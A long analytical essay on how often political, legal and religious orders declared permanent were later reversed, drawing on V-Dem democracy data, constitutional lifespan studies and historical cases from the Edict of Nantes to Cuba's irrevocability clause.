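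Spain's king left in 1931, and his grandson Juan Carlos took the throne in 1975, two days after the dictator Francisco Franco died. Franco had chosen him as successor and had assured Spaniards in 1969 that everything was "tied down, and well tied down". Within two years of Franco's death, the king's government held free elections, and the constitution of 1978 left the king a largely ceremonial role. Spain had therefore reversed both the fall of the monarchy in 1931 and the fall of democracy in 1939, although Franco had meant to prevent democracy's return.

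In Cambodia, a coup overthrew Norodom Sihanouk in 1970, and he became king again in 1993, after the Khmer Rouge, a Vietnamese invasion and an election run by the United Nations. Under the new constitution he reigned but did not govern. Hun Sen, prime minister since 1985 under the Vietnamese-backed regime, kept much of the power and seized the rest in 1997.

The title and the family returned in all four countries, so all four count as dynastic reversals, but perhaps only England's also restored who governed or under what law, and even that is doubtful. These cases also can't show how often overthrown monarchies return, because they include only those that did. Portugal, Russia, Germany, Austria and Italy all abandoned monarchy between 1910 and 1946, and none has gone back.

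### Democracies that turned back

The most encouraging figures concern democracy. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg combines experts' ratings into an index that scores each country's electoral democracy from 0 to 1. Its researchers call a sustained fall of at least 0.10 "autocratization". *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) measures how often such a fall was followed by a comparable rise. It counts a turnaround, later called a U-turn, if the rise began within five years after the fall stopped.

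Of the 204 episodes of autocratization that had finished by 2022, 98 had turnarounds, or 48 per cent. The share was 42 per cent for episodes before the mid-1990s and 70 per cent afterwards (32 of 46). Marina Nord's slides from November 2025 give 102 out of 198 up to 2023, or 52 per cent. The total number of episodes fell although the period grew by a year, presumably because V-Dem revises its past scores.

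Nord and colleagues left out forty episodes that were still under way at the end of 2022, which affects the recent figure. If all forty belong to the recent period, the share of that period's episodes that eventually turn around could be anywhere from 37 per cent, if none of the forty does, to 84 per cent, if all do. Leaving them out gives too much weight to countries that turned around quickly, just as leaving out empires that still stand overstates the risk of an empire ending.

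The count of 98 turnarounds includes repeated swings in the same country. Argentina accounts for five, all between 1930 and 1974, and most were followed by another coup or another decline in democracy. The count also includes countries that Germany and its allies occupied in the Second World War, which produced a clear spike in the 1940s. The liberation of the Netherlands can therefore appear both as the restoration of a state and as a return to democracy, so the two rates of about one half are not independent evidence.

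Of the 98 turnarounds, 44 started in a democracy. A V-Dem policy brief from January 2025 gives a separate rate for declines that began in democracies. There were 99 between 1900 and 2023, and 46 per cent ended in a U-turn after democracy had broken down. Nord and Staffan Lindberg write in the brief that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has returned to its former level after a decline lasting more than ten years. The ten years refer to the decline, not to the dictatorship that may follow it. Chile's democracy collapsed in 1973 and returned in 1990, but V-Dem does not count that as a U-turn because the decline had stopped long before the recovery began. Argentina's return in 1983 missed the five-year limit by one year.

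Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) re-examined V-Dem's cases in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* to see whether the recoveries lasted. Of the 68 U-turns up to 2022 that brought a country back to roughly its earlier democracy score, 36 took place in countries that were not democracies at the start or the end. Among the U-turns that did restore democracy, 81.8 per cent of the earlier ones held their level for at least five years, but nearly 90 per cent of those after 1994 did not.

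Bianchi and colleagues say that 21 countries returned to democracy after 1994 and that two of them, or 10.5 per cent, stayed democratic, but two is 10.5 per cent of 19. Five of the 21 completed their recovery only in 2022, the last year in the data, so it was too early to tell whether they would last. Without those five, the share is two out of 16, or 12.5 per cent, which does not change the conclusion much.

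The test of whether democratic gains lasted is more of a problem. A country failed if its score dropped by more than 0.05 within five years, half the fall that V-Dem requires for autocratization. The five years began when the upswing ended, when scores tend to be near their peak, so some decline is likely even in a country that stays democratic. A country could fail this test without coming close to dictatorship. The two countries that passed, Mali and Malawi, both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

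Vox's *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025) concluded that the two studies conflict less than they seem to. The V-Dem team found that 90 per cent of U-turns restored or improved the earlier level of democracy, while its critics found that the restored level seldom held, and these findings can both be true if many countries swing back and forth. *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman, 2025) puts the United States among the countries with a troubled recovery, since Donald Trump returned to office after the Biden presidency. The swings need not favour autocrats in the long run. *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* (Chong and Gradstein) uses V-Dem data for 202 countries from 1900 to 2024 and finds that autocracies' apparent advantage in durability largely disappears after allowing for historical composition.

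### Comparing the rates

| What had to return | Cases | Time allowed | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state that died violently | A few dozen deaths since 1816 | No limit given | About 50 per cent | Fazal |
| The old regime, after any revolution | 123 revolutions, 1900–2015 | Attempt within 10 years | 18 per cent | Clarke |
| The old regime, after a democratic revolution | Part of the updated list of 114 since 1900 | Soon after the revolution | About 30 per cent | Democracy Paradox |
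| The old regime, after a leftist or ethnonationalist revolution | Part of the same list | Soon after the revolution | Under 10 per cent | Democracy Paradox |
| A higher democracy score, after a large fall | 198 episodes, 1900–2023 | Rise begins within 5 years of the fall's end | 52 per cent | Nord |
| The same, where the country began as a democracy | 99 episodes, 1900–2023 | As above | 46 per cent | V-Dem |
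| A regained level of democracy that then held | About 20 recoveries since 1994 | Must hold for 5 years | About 10 per cent | Bianchi and colleagues |

The cases include conquests and revolutions whether or not anyone had called their results final, so none of these figures is the rate at which outcomes judged permanent were later reversed. The partition of Poland was declared permanent in writing and later reversed, but it does not appear in any of the seven rows.

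The rates cannot simply be adjusted, because it is unclear whether they are too high or too low. People often call an order permanent after it has already outlasted the years when most restorations happen. All of Clarke's 22 restorations began within ten years, so his 18 per cent cannot be used to estimate the risk to a regime that an observer called secure in its thirtieth year. But rulers also call orders permanent when they have only just founded them, as the First Emperor did, and those orders face the early risk as well as any later risk. The Spanish monarchy returned after 44 years and Poland after 123, so a ten-year window would have missed both.

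Restoration rates also miss endings without a reversal, such as the Soviet collapse of 1991, after which no tsar returned.

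## Laws, religions and customs that were meant to be final

Rulers and parliaments have also tried to make individual laws, faiths and customs permanent. One way is to make a law harder to repeal. A simple majority can repeal an ordinary statute, but most constitutions require more for an amendment, such as a two-thirds vote, the consent of the provinces or a referendum. Some constitutions make a few provisions even harder to amend, or forbid changing them at all. Lawyers call these entrenchment clauses, and about four in five of the national constitutions in force at the end of 2015 had at least one.

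Entrenchment makes lawful change harder by raising the number of people who must agree to it. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) considers a leader who doesn't want to follow the rules. The leader can amend the constitution, get judges to reinterpret it, or throw it out. Judges have no troops, so the last option fails only if officials, soldiers and citizens resist. They would be better off resisting together, but anyone who resists alone takes a great risk for nothing, so each may wait for the others. A written clause helps them by making clear when the leader has broken the rules, but it doesn't help much if few of them care about it.

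Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from standing again in 1938, but he declared it void in 1937, and few Brazilians defended it. Mexico has kept the one-term limit it imposed on its presidents in 1917, except for a few years after Congress loosened it in 1927 for Álvaro Obregón. An assassin killed Obregón before he could take office.

A government can also get around an entrenchment clause without breaking it. Under the South Africa Act of 1909, Parliament could take the vote from Black and mixed-race ("Coloured") men in the Cape only by a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together. It reached that majority in 1936 and moved Black voters to a separate roll. In the 1950s the National Party wanted to do the same to Coloured voters but lacked a two-thirds majority, and the courts struck down its first attempt. The government then enlarged the Senate from 48 members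 to 89, filled the new seats with its supporters, and got its two-thirds in 1956. The highest court accepted the result.

Portugal's 1976 constitution, which followed a revolution against a long dictatorship, listed 15 principles that no amendment could change, including collective ownership of the main means of production. But the drafters hadn't protected the list itself, so parliament rewrote it by ordinary amendment in 1989, three years after Portugal joined the European Communities. Albania's 1925 constitution also barred amendments to its republican form of government, but President Ahmet Zogu made himself king in 1928. His new constitution had the same kind of clause protecting the monarchy.

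### How long constitutions last

Elkins and his colleagues tried to identify every constitution of every independent state since 1789 and found 792. By 2006, governments had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. They estimate that half of all constitutions end within 18 years and only 19 per cent last 50. About 7 per cent don't last two years. The average lifespan was 32 years in western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. It has also fallen over time, from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 since.

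*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) puts the median lifespan of a national constitution at 19 years. The publisher's page gives "nine", which must be a misprint.

A median lifespan of 18 years implies a yearly risk of nearly 4 per cent, more than eight times the risk that Arbesman found for empires. If that risk were constant, about 15 per cent of constitutions would reach 50. The estimate of 19 per cent suggests that the risk falls somewhat with age, unlike that of the empires and states whose risk stayed level or rose. The team's own tests also point to a decline. As with old states, this may be partly because the weakest fail early. Few constitutions last long enough to show how the risk changes later, though Sweden's lasted 165 years before the Swedes replaced it in 1974.

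Making a constitution hard to amend seems to make it less likely to last. The team estimated that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that is hard to amend. When a constitution no longer suits the people in power and they can't amend it, they tend to replace it.

But this result is about how long the documents last. The team counted a constitution as surviving as long as people changed it by its own amendment procedure, however much they changed. South Korea has rewritten its constitution several times in this way. A flexible constitution may therefore last for a century while little of its original content does. Usually, though, amendments change a constitution much less than replacement does. Across 92 features, the text after a year of amendments correlated at 0.98 with the text before, while a replacement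 correlated at only 0.53 with its predecessor.

The rules may also have less effect on the 70 and 13 per cent figures than they appear to. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, found that the amendment rule predicts constitutional change less well than a country's "amendment culture", measured by how often people had amended the previous constitution. Countries used to gradual change may simply choose flexible rules.

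### The Edict of Nantes

Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes in April 1598 to end decades of war between Catholics and Protestants. It let Protestants worship in certain places and hold public office. Henry calls it a "perpetual and irrevocable edict" in the translation in Macmillan's *A French King Establishes Limited Religious Toleration*. The phrase was a standard formula for French laws with no fixed term. According to Musée protestant's *The Edict of Nantes (1598)*, it meant that no new edict could revoke this one. The Parlements, the royal courts that registered new laws, registered the main articles, which limited how a king could repeal them, according to History of War's *Edict of Nantes, 13 April 1598*.

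Henry IV gave the Protestants more practical protection in a warrant separate from the Edict of Nantes and valid for only eight years. It granted them 150 places of refuge, including 51 garrisoned strongholds. Henry renewed it in 1606, and his widow, Marie de' Medici, renewed it in 1611. After Louis XIII defeated the Protestants in further wars, he abolished the strongholds in the Peace of Alès of 1629. The edict still promised the Protestants toleration, but they could no longer defend it by force.

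From the 1660s, Louis XIV's officials interpreted the Edict of Nantes as narrowly as they could and closed Protestant churches that they judged to lack a sufficient legal basis. In the 1680s the king lodged troops in Protestant homes until the families converted. In October 1685, 87 years after the edict was issued, he revoked it with the Edict of Fontainebleau, on the ground that most Protestants had become Catholics and no longer needed it. The Parlement of Paris registered the revocation within days.

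Louis also called the new edict perpetual and irrevocable. Perhaps 200,000 Protestants left France, but many more stayed, and some worshipped secretly in the southern hills. The edict lasted 102 years, 15 more than the first, until Louis XVI legally recognized Protestants' marriages and births in 1787. The Revolution then gave Protestants freedom of worship.

### The suppression of the Jesuits

Pope Clement XIV suppressed the Jesuits, a Catholic order formally called the Society of Jesus, on 21 July 1773. Portugal, France and Spain had already expelled them. According to Boston College's *Dominus ac Redemptor (1773)*, which reproduces the papal brief in English, the cardinals chose Clement partly because he had assured the Bourbon kings that he would suppress the order. Shore (2020) notes that few people were surprised, since the Jesuits had been under attack for more than half a century.

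Clement wanted the brief to be "always and for ever valid, firm, and efficacious". He forbade appeals, declared any contrary judgment void in advance, and ordered the clergy not to discuss the matter without permission. But in the same brief he abolished privileges that earlier popes had confirmed, and he could not stop a later pope from doing the same to his decision.

To justify suppressing the Jesuits, Clement listed religious orders that previous popes had closed or demoted. Innocent X had reduced one of them, a teaching order called the Pious Schools, to a simple congregation without vows in the 1640s, but the papacy had since restored its full status. Popes had suppressed nine other orders on the list outright, from the Templars in 1312 to three small orders in 1668, and none of the nine seems to have returned. Clement wanted precedents, so he had no reason to include many suppressions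 that failed, but the list still suggests that the Jesuits' return was unusual.

The Jesuits survived because the brief suppressing them depended on local rulers and bishops to carry it out. *Jesuit Restoration* (McCoog, 2014) describes how a network of former Jesuits outlasted the suppression. The prince-bishop of Liège, who ruled a small state in what is now Belgium, asked the English Jesuits there to give up only their customs, habit and vow of obedience to the order. He continued to ordain suitable candidates from their college, which supplied successors to the former Jesuits working in England. Catherine II of Russia, who was Orthodox and valued the Jesuits' schools, banned publication of the brief in her lands, so about 200 Jesuits there carried on as before. Pius VII restored the order worldwide on 7 August 1814, 41 years after the suppression.

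The Bourbon kings pressed Pope Clement XIV to suppress the Jesuits in 1773. By 1814, when Pius VII restored the order, the suppression no longer suited anyone with the power to maintain it. The French Revolution and Napoleon had driven most of the Bourbons from their thrones, those who had returned were weaker, and Pius wanted allies against revolutionary ideas.

### Slavery in the French colonies

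On 4 February 1794 the National Convention, France's revolutionary parliament, abolished slavery in all French colonies. The constitution of 1795 protected the decree further by putting the colonies under the same constitutional law as France. Napoleon Bonaparte removed that protection in December 1799, when his own constitution put the colonies under special laws. That same month he assured the people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, that the freedom and equality of Black people there would never be infringed.

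In May 1802 Napoleon Bonaparte signed a law that maintained slavery, under the rules in force before 1789, in the colonies that Britain was handing back to France. Abolition had never taken effect in Martinique, the most important of these. In Guadeloupe, however, people had been free since 1794. French troops landed there in May 1802 and defeated the Black soldiers who resisted under Louis Delgrès, and Bonaparte's government then restored slavery.

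Napoleon sent an army to Saint-Domingue, where the governor, Toussaint Louverture, had issued a constitution in 1801 that declared servitude abolished forever. The French captured Toussaint, but news that they had restored slavery in Guadeloupe helped turn his former officers against them. After defeating the French, the officers declared Haiti independent in January 1804, and slavery never became legal there again.

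Guadeloupe and Saint-Domingue had gained abolition in the same period and faced the same government in Paris, but only Saint-Domingue's former slaves won their war. They had an army and outnumbered Guadeloupe's former slaves several times over. Yellow fever also killed much of the French force, and Britain went back to war with France in 1803. The wording of the 1794 decree does not explain the difference.

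Slavery lasted another 46 years in the other French colonies, until the Second Republic abolished it on 27 April 1848. No French government has restored it since, and today no state permits it by law.

### Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution banned the making, transport and sale of alcoholic drink. The states ratified it in January 1919, and it took effect a year later. Its supporters had good reason to think it would last. No amendment had ever been repealed, and repeal would require another amendment, which two-thirds of each house of Congress must normally propose and three-quarters of the states must ratify. Any 13 of the 48 states could therefore block it. According to *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, one ranking tied the US Constitution with seven others as the hardest to amend.

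Morris Sheppard, the Texas senator who had introduced the Prohibition amendment, said in 1930 that it had as much chance of repeal as a humming bird had of flying to Mars "with the Washington Monument tied to its tail". In February 1933 he spoke against repeal in the Senate for eight and a half hours without help from any other senator, according to WordDisk's *Morris Sheppard*, but the Senate approved it by 63 votes to 23. Time's *Humming Bird to Mars* recalled his remark later that year, when Texas became the 23rd state in a row to vote for repeal, by a majority of 114,000. Sheppard's home town, Texarkana, also voted for repeal.

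Sheppard was right that 13 states could stop repeal, but he wrongly assumed that opinion in the dry states would not change. Millions of people had ignored the law. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had supported Prohibition, wrote in a 1932 letter reprinted by Oxford University Press that many of the best citizens had "openly and unabashedly disregarded" it. The Depression made the lost jobs and taxes harder to defend, and the Democrats won that year's election on a platform that called for repeal. Requiring many states to agree gives a law little protection when opinion changes in most of the country at once, as it did then.

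Congress took the unusual step of sending repeal to specially elected state conventions, because many state legislatures still favoured Prohibition or feared its supporters. Utah became the 36th state to ratify on 5 December 1933, less than ten months after Congress proposed the change. National Prohibition had lasted 14 years from its ratification. Repeal let each state keep its own ban, and Mississippi kept one until 1966.

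### England's changes of religion

Between 1534 and 1559, England's rulers repeatedly changed the country's official religion. In 1534 Parliament declared Henry VIII and his successors supreme head of the Church of England, in place of the pope. Under Henry's son Edward VI, Parliament imposed two Protestant prayer books, in 1549 and 1552. After Edward died at 15, his Catholic half-sister Mary I had Parliament submit to the pope in November 1554 and repeal the royal supremacy early in 1555.

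Mary I could not restore everything the Catholic Church had lost. Henry VIII had closed the monasteries and sold much of their land, and many of the buyers or their heirs sat in Parliament. They accepted the pope's authority only after he let them keep their estates.

Mary I died childless in November 1558, on the same day as Reginald Pole, her archbishop of Canterbury. In 1559 her Protestant half-sister Elizabeth I had Parliament restore the royal supremacy, in an act meant to extinguish foreign religious authority "for ever". This was the fourth religious settlement in 25 years, and an observer in 1560 could reasonably have expected a fifth. But the settlement has lasted, apart from the upheavals of the 1640s and 1650s, and the monarch is still supreme governor of the Church of England.

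The act of 1559 outlasted the earlier ones because Elizabeth reigned for 44 years and Mary for only five, not because it was better drafted. By the time Elizabeth died, few people in England could remember Catholic worship as the normal practice of their parish.

### Money and Buddhism under the Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that took Phnom Penh in April 1975, abolished money, markets and private property, and blew up the national bank. They forced Buddhist monks to leave the monkhood, killed many of them, and used pagodas as storehouses and prisons. Their 1976 constitution allowed any religion except "reactionary" ones, but in practice it protected none. In 1978 Yun Yat, the minister for culture and propaganda, declared that Buddhism was dead.

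Vietnamese forces took Phnom Penh in January 1979. That September, monks from Vietnam ordained seven Cambodians in the capital, and in March 1980 the new government reintroduced banknotes. The government allowed only older men to become monks until 1988, and the 1993 constitution made Buddhism the state religion.

Money and Buddhism returned quickly because almost every surviving adult had grown up with them. People still understood prices, and villagers knew how a pagoda should work even where no monks were left. Much else did not recover. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of perhaps a fifth of the population, including many of the teachers and senior monks, and many manuscripts are lost. If the regime had lasted seventy years, as communist rule did in much of the Soviet Union, the memories of money and Buddhism might have died out too.

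### Hebrew

Hebrew returned as a native language after everyone who had spoken it from birth had been dead for many centuries. Jews in Palestine had mostly stopped speaking it at home by about AD 200, in favour of Aramaic and Greek. No one decreed the change. Jews still prayed in Hebrew and wrote laws, letters and poems in it, and travellers from different countries sometimes spoke it to one another.

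Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, a Russian-born journalist, settled in Jerusalem in 1881 and insisted that his household speak only Hebrew. His son, born in 1882, is usually counted as the first native speaker in modern times. Theodor Herzl, the founder of political Zionism, thought the project hopeless and asked in *The Jewish State* (1896) who among his readers knew enough Hebrew to buy a railway ticket. But Jewish immigrants to Palestine spoke Yiddish, Russian, Arabic, Ladino and other languages, so their children needed a common one, and schools began to teach in Hebrew. Britain made Hebrew an official language of Palestine in 1922, and millions of people now speak it as their first language.

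Hebrew was revived as an everyday spoken language after about 1,700 years, a far longer gap than for any other reversal here. Modern Hebrew differs a good deal from the ancient language. It has many new words, and European languages have partly shaped its sentence patterns, but an educated Israeli can still read much of the Bible.

Languages that lose all their native speakers almost never regain them, and Hebrew is an exception. Latin and Coptic also had scriptures and priests to preserve them, but neither has regained a community of native speakers. Hebrew had a large body of texts and also a mixed population that needed a shared language.

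### Decrees that still stand

In the Treaty of Windsor of 9 May 1386, Richard II of England and João I of Portugal made a perpetual alliance between their kingdoms. Both countries still regard it as in force after 640 years, but it may not have lasted continuously. From 1580 to 1640 the kings of Spain also ruled Portugal, and Portuguese ships sailed in the Armada that attacked England in 1588. Under Taagepera's rule, a break counts as an end if it exceeds 30 per cent of the time already lasted. The sixty-year break is 31 per cent of the 194 years from 1386 to 1580, so by this rule the alliance ended in 1580. If the alliance is counted from an earlier treaty of 1373, the break is 29 per cent and the alliance continued.

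The alliance between Britain and Portugal has survived partly because it has usually required little of either country. Britain sent Portugal an ultimatum in 1890 over land in southern Africa, but neither country ended the alliance. In 1943 Britain invoked it to gain the use of bases in the Azores, though Portugal otherwise stayed neutral in the Second World War.

Norway has the oldest ban on certain constitutional amendments that is still in force. Its 1814 constitution forbids any amendment that would contradict its principles or alter its spirit, a rule so vague that a court would struggle to apply it. A French clause of 1884 forbids any change to the republican form of government, and the constitutions of 1946 and 1958 repeated it. France has had no king since the clause was adopted, but the clause did not prevent the end of the Third Republic in 1940, when parliament gave full powers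 to Marshal Pétain and he replaced the Republic with an authoritarian "French State".

West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 has the best-known unamendable clause. Under Article 79, no amendment may touch the principles of human dignity, democracy, the rule of law or the division of the country into federal states. The drafters had in mind the Enabling Act of March 1933, which gave Hitler the power to make laws. Parliament passed it with the two-thirds majority the constitution required, after the Nazis had arrested or driven off the Communist deputies and sent stormtroopers to the chamber. The drafters knew that a clause would not stop another dictator, but they wanted to deny him what one of them called a "mask of legality".

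Germany has amended the Basic Law dozens of times and kept it at reunification in 1990, but no government has seriously tried to remove the principles its eternity clause protects. After 77 years, it is therefore hard to tell how much of their durability comes from the clause and how much from most Germans' support for them. Article 146 also allows the German people to lawfully replace the Basic Law with a new constitution.

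In June 2002, after dissidents had collected more than 11,000 signatures for a referendum on reform, Cuba's National Assembly amended the constitution to declare socialism irrevocable and to say that the country would never return to capitalism. The 2019 constitution keeps the irrevocability clause and forbids amending it.

In June 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Assembly approved 176 economic and social measures. *Las transformaciones económico-sociales en Cuba* (Cubadebate, 2026), published on a state news site, describes them as reshaping property relations, planning and the role of the market. President Miguel Díaz-Canel told the Assembly afterwards, "We are not abandoning socialism" (Castillo, 2026, *Cuba's Constitutional Trap*). But the activist Madelyn Sardiñas Padrón argues that Cuba today has no socialism, rule of law or social justice (Dominguez, 2026, *Cuban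 Constitution Declares a Socialist State That Was Never Real*).

The institutions were still working at the end of November 2026, when the Assembly's president called its next session for 17 December, according to Cubadebate's *Convocan al octavo período ordinario de sesiones de la Asamblea Nacional* (2026). After 24 years, the clause has held as measured by the wording of the constitution or the party in power, but it may already be failing, without any amendment, to protect the economic system it was meant to preserve.

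### Claims and outcomes

The table lists 17 imposed orders, plus the loss of spoken Hebrew, which nobody imposed. Not all of the orders came with words like "for ever", but none was given an end date. Later governments or popes reversed 11 of the 17, after a median of 13 years. Eight of the 11 reversals came within 20 years, and all six orders that still stand are older than that. Clarke found a similar early risk for revolutionary governments. But most of these cases are included because they are famous, so 11 out of 17 is not an estimate of how often such orders fail.

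| Claim or order | Date | Outcome by December 2026 | Years until reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew ceases to be a native language (no decree) | About AD 200 | Native speakers again from 1882 | About 1,700 |
| "Perpetual" Anglo-Portuguese alliance | 1386 | Stands, despite the break of 1580–1640 | None in 640 |
| Henry VIII and his successors head the English Church | 1534 | Mary I restored the pope's authority in 1554 | 20 |
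| England returns to the pope | 1554 | Elizabeth I broke with Rome in 1559 | 5 |
| Foreign religious authority in England ends "for ever" | 1559 | Stands | None in 467 |
| "Perpetual and irrevocable" Edict of Nantes | 1598 | Louis XIV revoked it in 1685 | 87 |
| "Perpetual and irrevocable" revocation of that edict | 1685 | Louis XVI gave Protestants civil status in 1787 | 102 |
| Suppression of the Jesuits, "for ever valid" | 1773 | Pius VII restored them in 1814 | 41 |
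| Abolition of slavery in the French colonies | 1794 | Bonaparte restored slavery in 1802; final abolition in 1848 | 8 |
| Servitude abolished forever in Saint-Domingue | 1801 | Stands in Haiti | None in 225 |
| No amendment against the spirit of Norway's constitution | 1814 | Stands | None in 212 |
| US Prohibition, with repeal supposedly impossible | 1919 | The states ratified repeal in 1933 | 14 |
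| Unamendable republic in Albania | 1925 | The president made himself king in 1928 | 3 |
| Unamendable principles in Germany's Basic Law | 1949 | Stand | None in 77 |
| Khmer Rouge abolition of money | 1975 | Banknotes returned in 1980 | 5 |
| Khmer Rouge abolition of Buddhism | 1975 | Ordinations resumed in 1979 | 4 |
| Unamendable collective ownership in Portugal | 1976 | Parliament rewrote the clause in 1989 | 13 |
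| "Irrevocable" socialism in Cuba | 2002 | The clause stands; the economy is changing | None in 24 |

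## How well contemporaries judged what would last

People who draft an unamendable clause may not expect it to last. To learn how well people judge permanence, we need dated statements of what they expected, about political orders whose fate we now know. Many such statements survive from the twentieth century, though some were boasts.

### Two boasts

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony whose white minority government declared independence in 1965 to avoid majority rule. In March 1976 its prime minister, Ian Smith, said that he did not believe in black majority rule ever, "not in a thousand years", according to the quotation site Quotewise. Time quotes him that month on handing the country to a black majority, "as far as I am concerned, we never will". On 24 September he announced that his government would accept majority rule within two years. According to the BBC's *White rule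 in Rhodesia to end*, he made clear that he was doing so only under pressure. By January 1979 he was urging white voters to approve a constitution based on majority rule, and Robert Mugabe won the election of 1980.

When Ian Smith said he didn't believe in black majority rule in Rhodesia, "not in a thousand years", he was telling white voters what he would refuse, while guerrillas were fighting his government. People often quote the remark as a failed prophecy, but "I don't believe in" can also mean "I am against". Smith went on to say that he believed in black and white people working together and that a sudden switch from white to black rule would be a disaster. He could not keep refusing because South Africa, which supplied much of Rhodesia's fuel and arms, wanted a settlement.

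On 19 January 1989 Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader since 1971, vowed that the Berlin Wall would still be standing in 100 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Berlin Wall Will Stand 100 Years, Honecker Vows*. The American and West German foreign ministers had called for its demolition, which he thought hypocritical given the American barriers on the Mexican border. *How much longer will the Wall survive?*, on a German website about the Wall, gives a fuller version of the remark, in which Honecker said the Wall would be there in 50 years and in 100 "if the reasons for its presence still persist". With that condition, he promised little more than that the Wall would stay as long as his government needed it. East German officials opened it on 9 November, 294 days later.

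Honecker was no more wrong about East Germany's future than most people who had no reason to boast about it. Protests were growing, but almost nobody in January 1989 expected the Wall to fall soon. On 6 October, in a speech translated in *Erich Honecker on the 40th Anniversary of the Founding of the GDR*, he was still describing what his state would prove in its fifth decade. Country Studies recounts that 70,000 people marched in Leipzig three days later and the police did nothing. Honecker resigned on 18 October, and East Germany joined West Germany on 3 October 1990, less than a year into that fifth decade.

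### Burnham and the winning side

James Burnham, an American political theorist with no regime to defend, argued in *The Managerial Revolution* (written in 1940 and published in 1941) that capitalism was giving way to rule by managers, officials and soldiers. He predicted that three super-states, centred on Germany, Japan and the United States, would divide the world, and he called Germany's conquest of Europe "irreversible". He also expected Germany to beat Britain before attacking and defeating the Soviet Union. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 while Britain was still fighting, and by May 1945 the Allies had reversed the whole conquest.

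The novelist George Orwell dated each of these forecasts in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946). When German troops were in the suburbs of Moscow, Burnham wrote that the Soviet Union was breaking apart. In early 1944, soon after a new treaty between the Soviet Union and Japan, he predicted that the two would join forces against the United States. That winter, as Soviet armies advanced quickly through eastern Europe, he thought they were close to conquering all of Eurasia. Orwell wrote that Burnham was each time "predicting a continuation of the thing that is happening", and that within five years he had forecast first German domination of Russia and then Russian domination of Germany.

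Orwell blamed this on cowardice and the worship of power, which made whoever was winning look invincible. That may be true of Burnham, but the habit can have a more innocent cause. Expecting things to go on as they are is usually right but fails at turning points, and Burnham wrote in a period with several. Orwell's other criticism is more useful for judging permanence. He thought Burnham expected change to be too fast and too complete, and forgot how much of one period survives into the next.

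Orwell's forecasts in the essay were only partly right. He described capitalism as "now obviously doomed" and thought a return to it in Russia less likely than ever, after about fifteen years of watching states take over more of the economy. Russia sold off most of its state industry in the 1990s. He was closer on the Russian regime, which he wrote "will either democratize itself, or it will perish". It partly democratized and then collapsed, 45 years later. He gave no date, though, and he thought that its existing policies could only lead to an atomic war.

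### Scholars on communist regimes

In *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski argued that Nazi Germany and the communist states were a new kind of dictatorship, with an official ideology, a single party, a police force that used terror, a centrally directed economy, and monopolies of weapons and mass communication. When the book came out, the Harvard Crimson reported in "Friedrich, Brzezinski Prophesy Reds Will Stir" that they thought an internal revolution was unlikely to overthrow such a regime, except in the satellite countries.

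The exception was correct. Hungarians rose against their government in 1956, and only Soviet tanks saved it. In 1989 crowds helped to bring down the governments of East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Romania. The forecast about the Soviet Union was also right if read narrowly, because no popular revolution overthrew the regime. Its own leader loosened its controls, some of his colleagues tried and failed to remove him in a coup in August 1991, and the republics left. A reader in 1956 who concluded that the Soviet regime was safe would still have been wrong, because the book ruled out only one way a regime can end.

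According to Brooker's *Non-Democratic Regimes*, Friedrich and Brzezinski also expected a single leader to replace the group that took over when Stalin died in 1953. Nikita Khrushchev did become leader, but he never had Stalin's power, and his colleagues removed him in 1964. Later theorists had to loosen the model when no new Stalin emerged. Isaac Deutscher, Stalin's biographer, had argued in 1953 that running a modern industrial state would eventually push the regime towards democracy from within. He was closer to right about how the change began, but not about how it ended. Brzezinski also changed his mind, and in *The Grand Failure*, published early in 1989, he described communism as in terminal crisis.

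Jeane Kirkpatrick, a political scientist who soon afterwards became Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, argued in *Dictatorships and Double Standards* (1979) that right-wing autocracies sometimes became democracies but no communist society had ever done so. The century's history, she wrote, gave "no grounds for expecting that radical totalitarian regimes will transform themselves". Her argument influenced American policy. According to Brookings' *Iran's revolution and the problem of autocratic allies*, her article probably did more than any other piece of writing to shape how foreign policy elites saw the Iranian revolution of 1979.

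Jeane Kirkpatrick wrote in 1979 that democracy was far more likely in Brazil, Argentina and Chile than in Cuba, in Taiwan than in mainland China, in South Korea than in North Korea, and in Zaire than in Angola. Five of these six comparisons proved right. Argentina returned to elected government in 1983, Brazil in 1985 and Chile in 1990. South Korea held a direct presidential election in 1987, and Taiwan did so in 1996. Cuba, China and North Korea are still one-party states. The exception is Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where a rebel army drove out the dictator Mobutu in 1997. Neither it nor Angola has become a democracy.

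Kirkpatrick's general claim held up for about ten years. By the end of 1990 Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had all held free elections, and in Poland and Hungary the ruling parties had negotiated the change with the opposition. Her defenders can argue that these regimes depended on Moscow and so did not transform themselves, but that argument does not apply to the Soviet Union, where the party leader started the reforms.

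She was right that no communist regime had become a democracy by 1979, but the record was short. Communist governments had ruled for roughly 500 years in total across all countries. If each had faced a 0.3 per cent chance a year of turning into a democracy, the chance of seeing no case in 500 years would have been exp(−0.003 × 500), or 22 per cent. At 0.6 per cent a year, it would have been 5 per cent. The absence of cases therefore could not rule out a risk as high as the one Arbesman found for empires. The calculation also assumes that each regime's fate was independent of the others, but the east European regimes all relied on Soviet backing. Once Moscow withdrew it, they fell within months of each other, which surprised nearly everyone.

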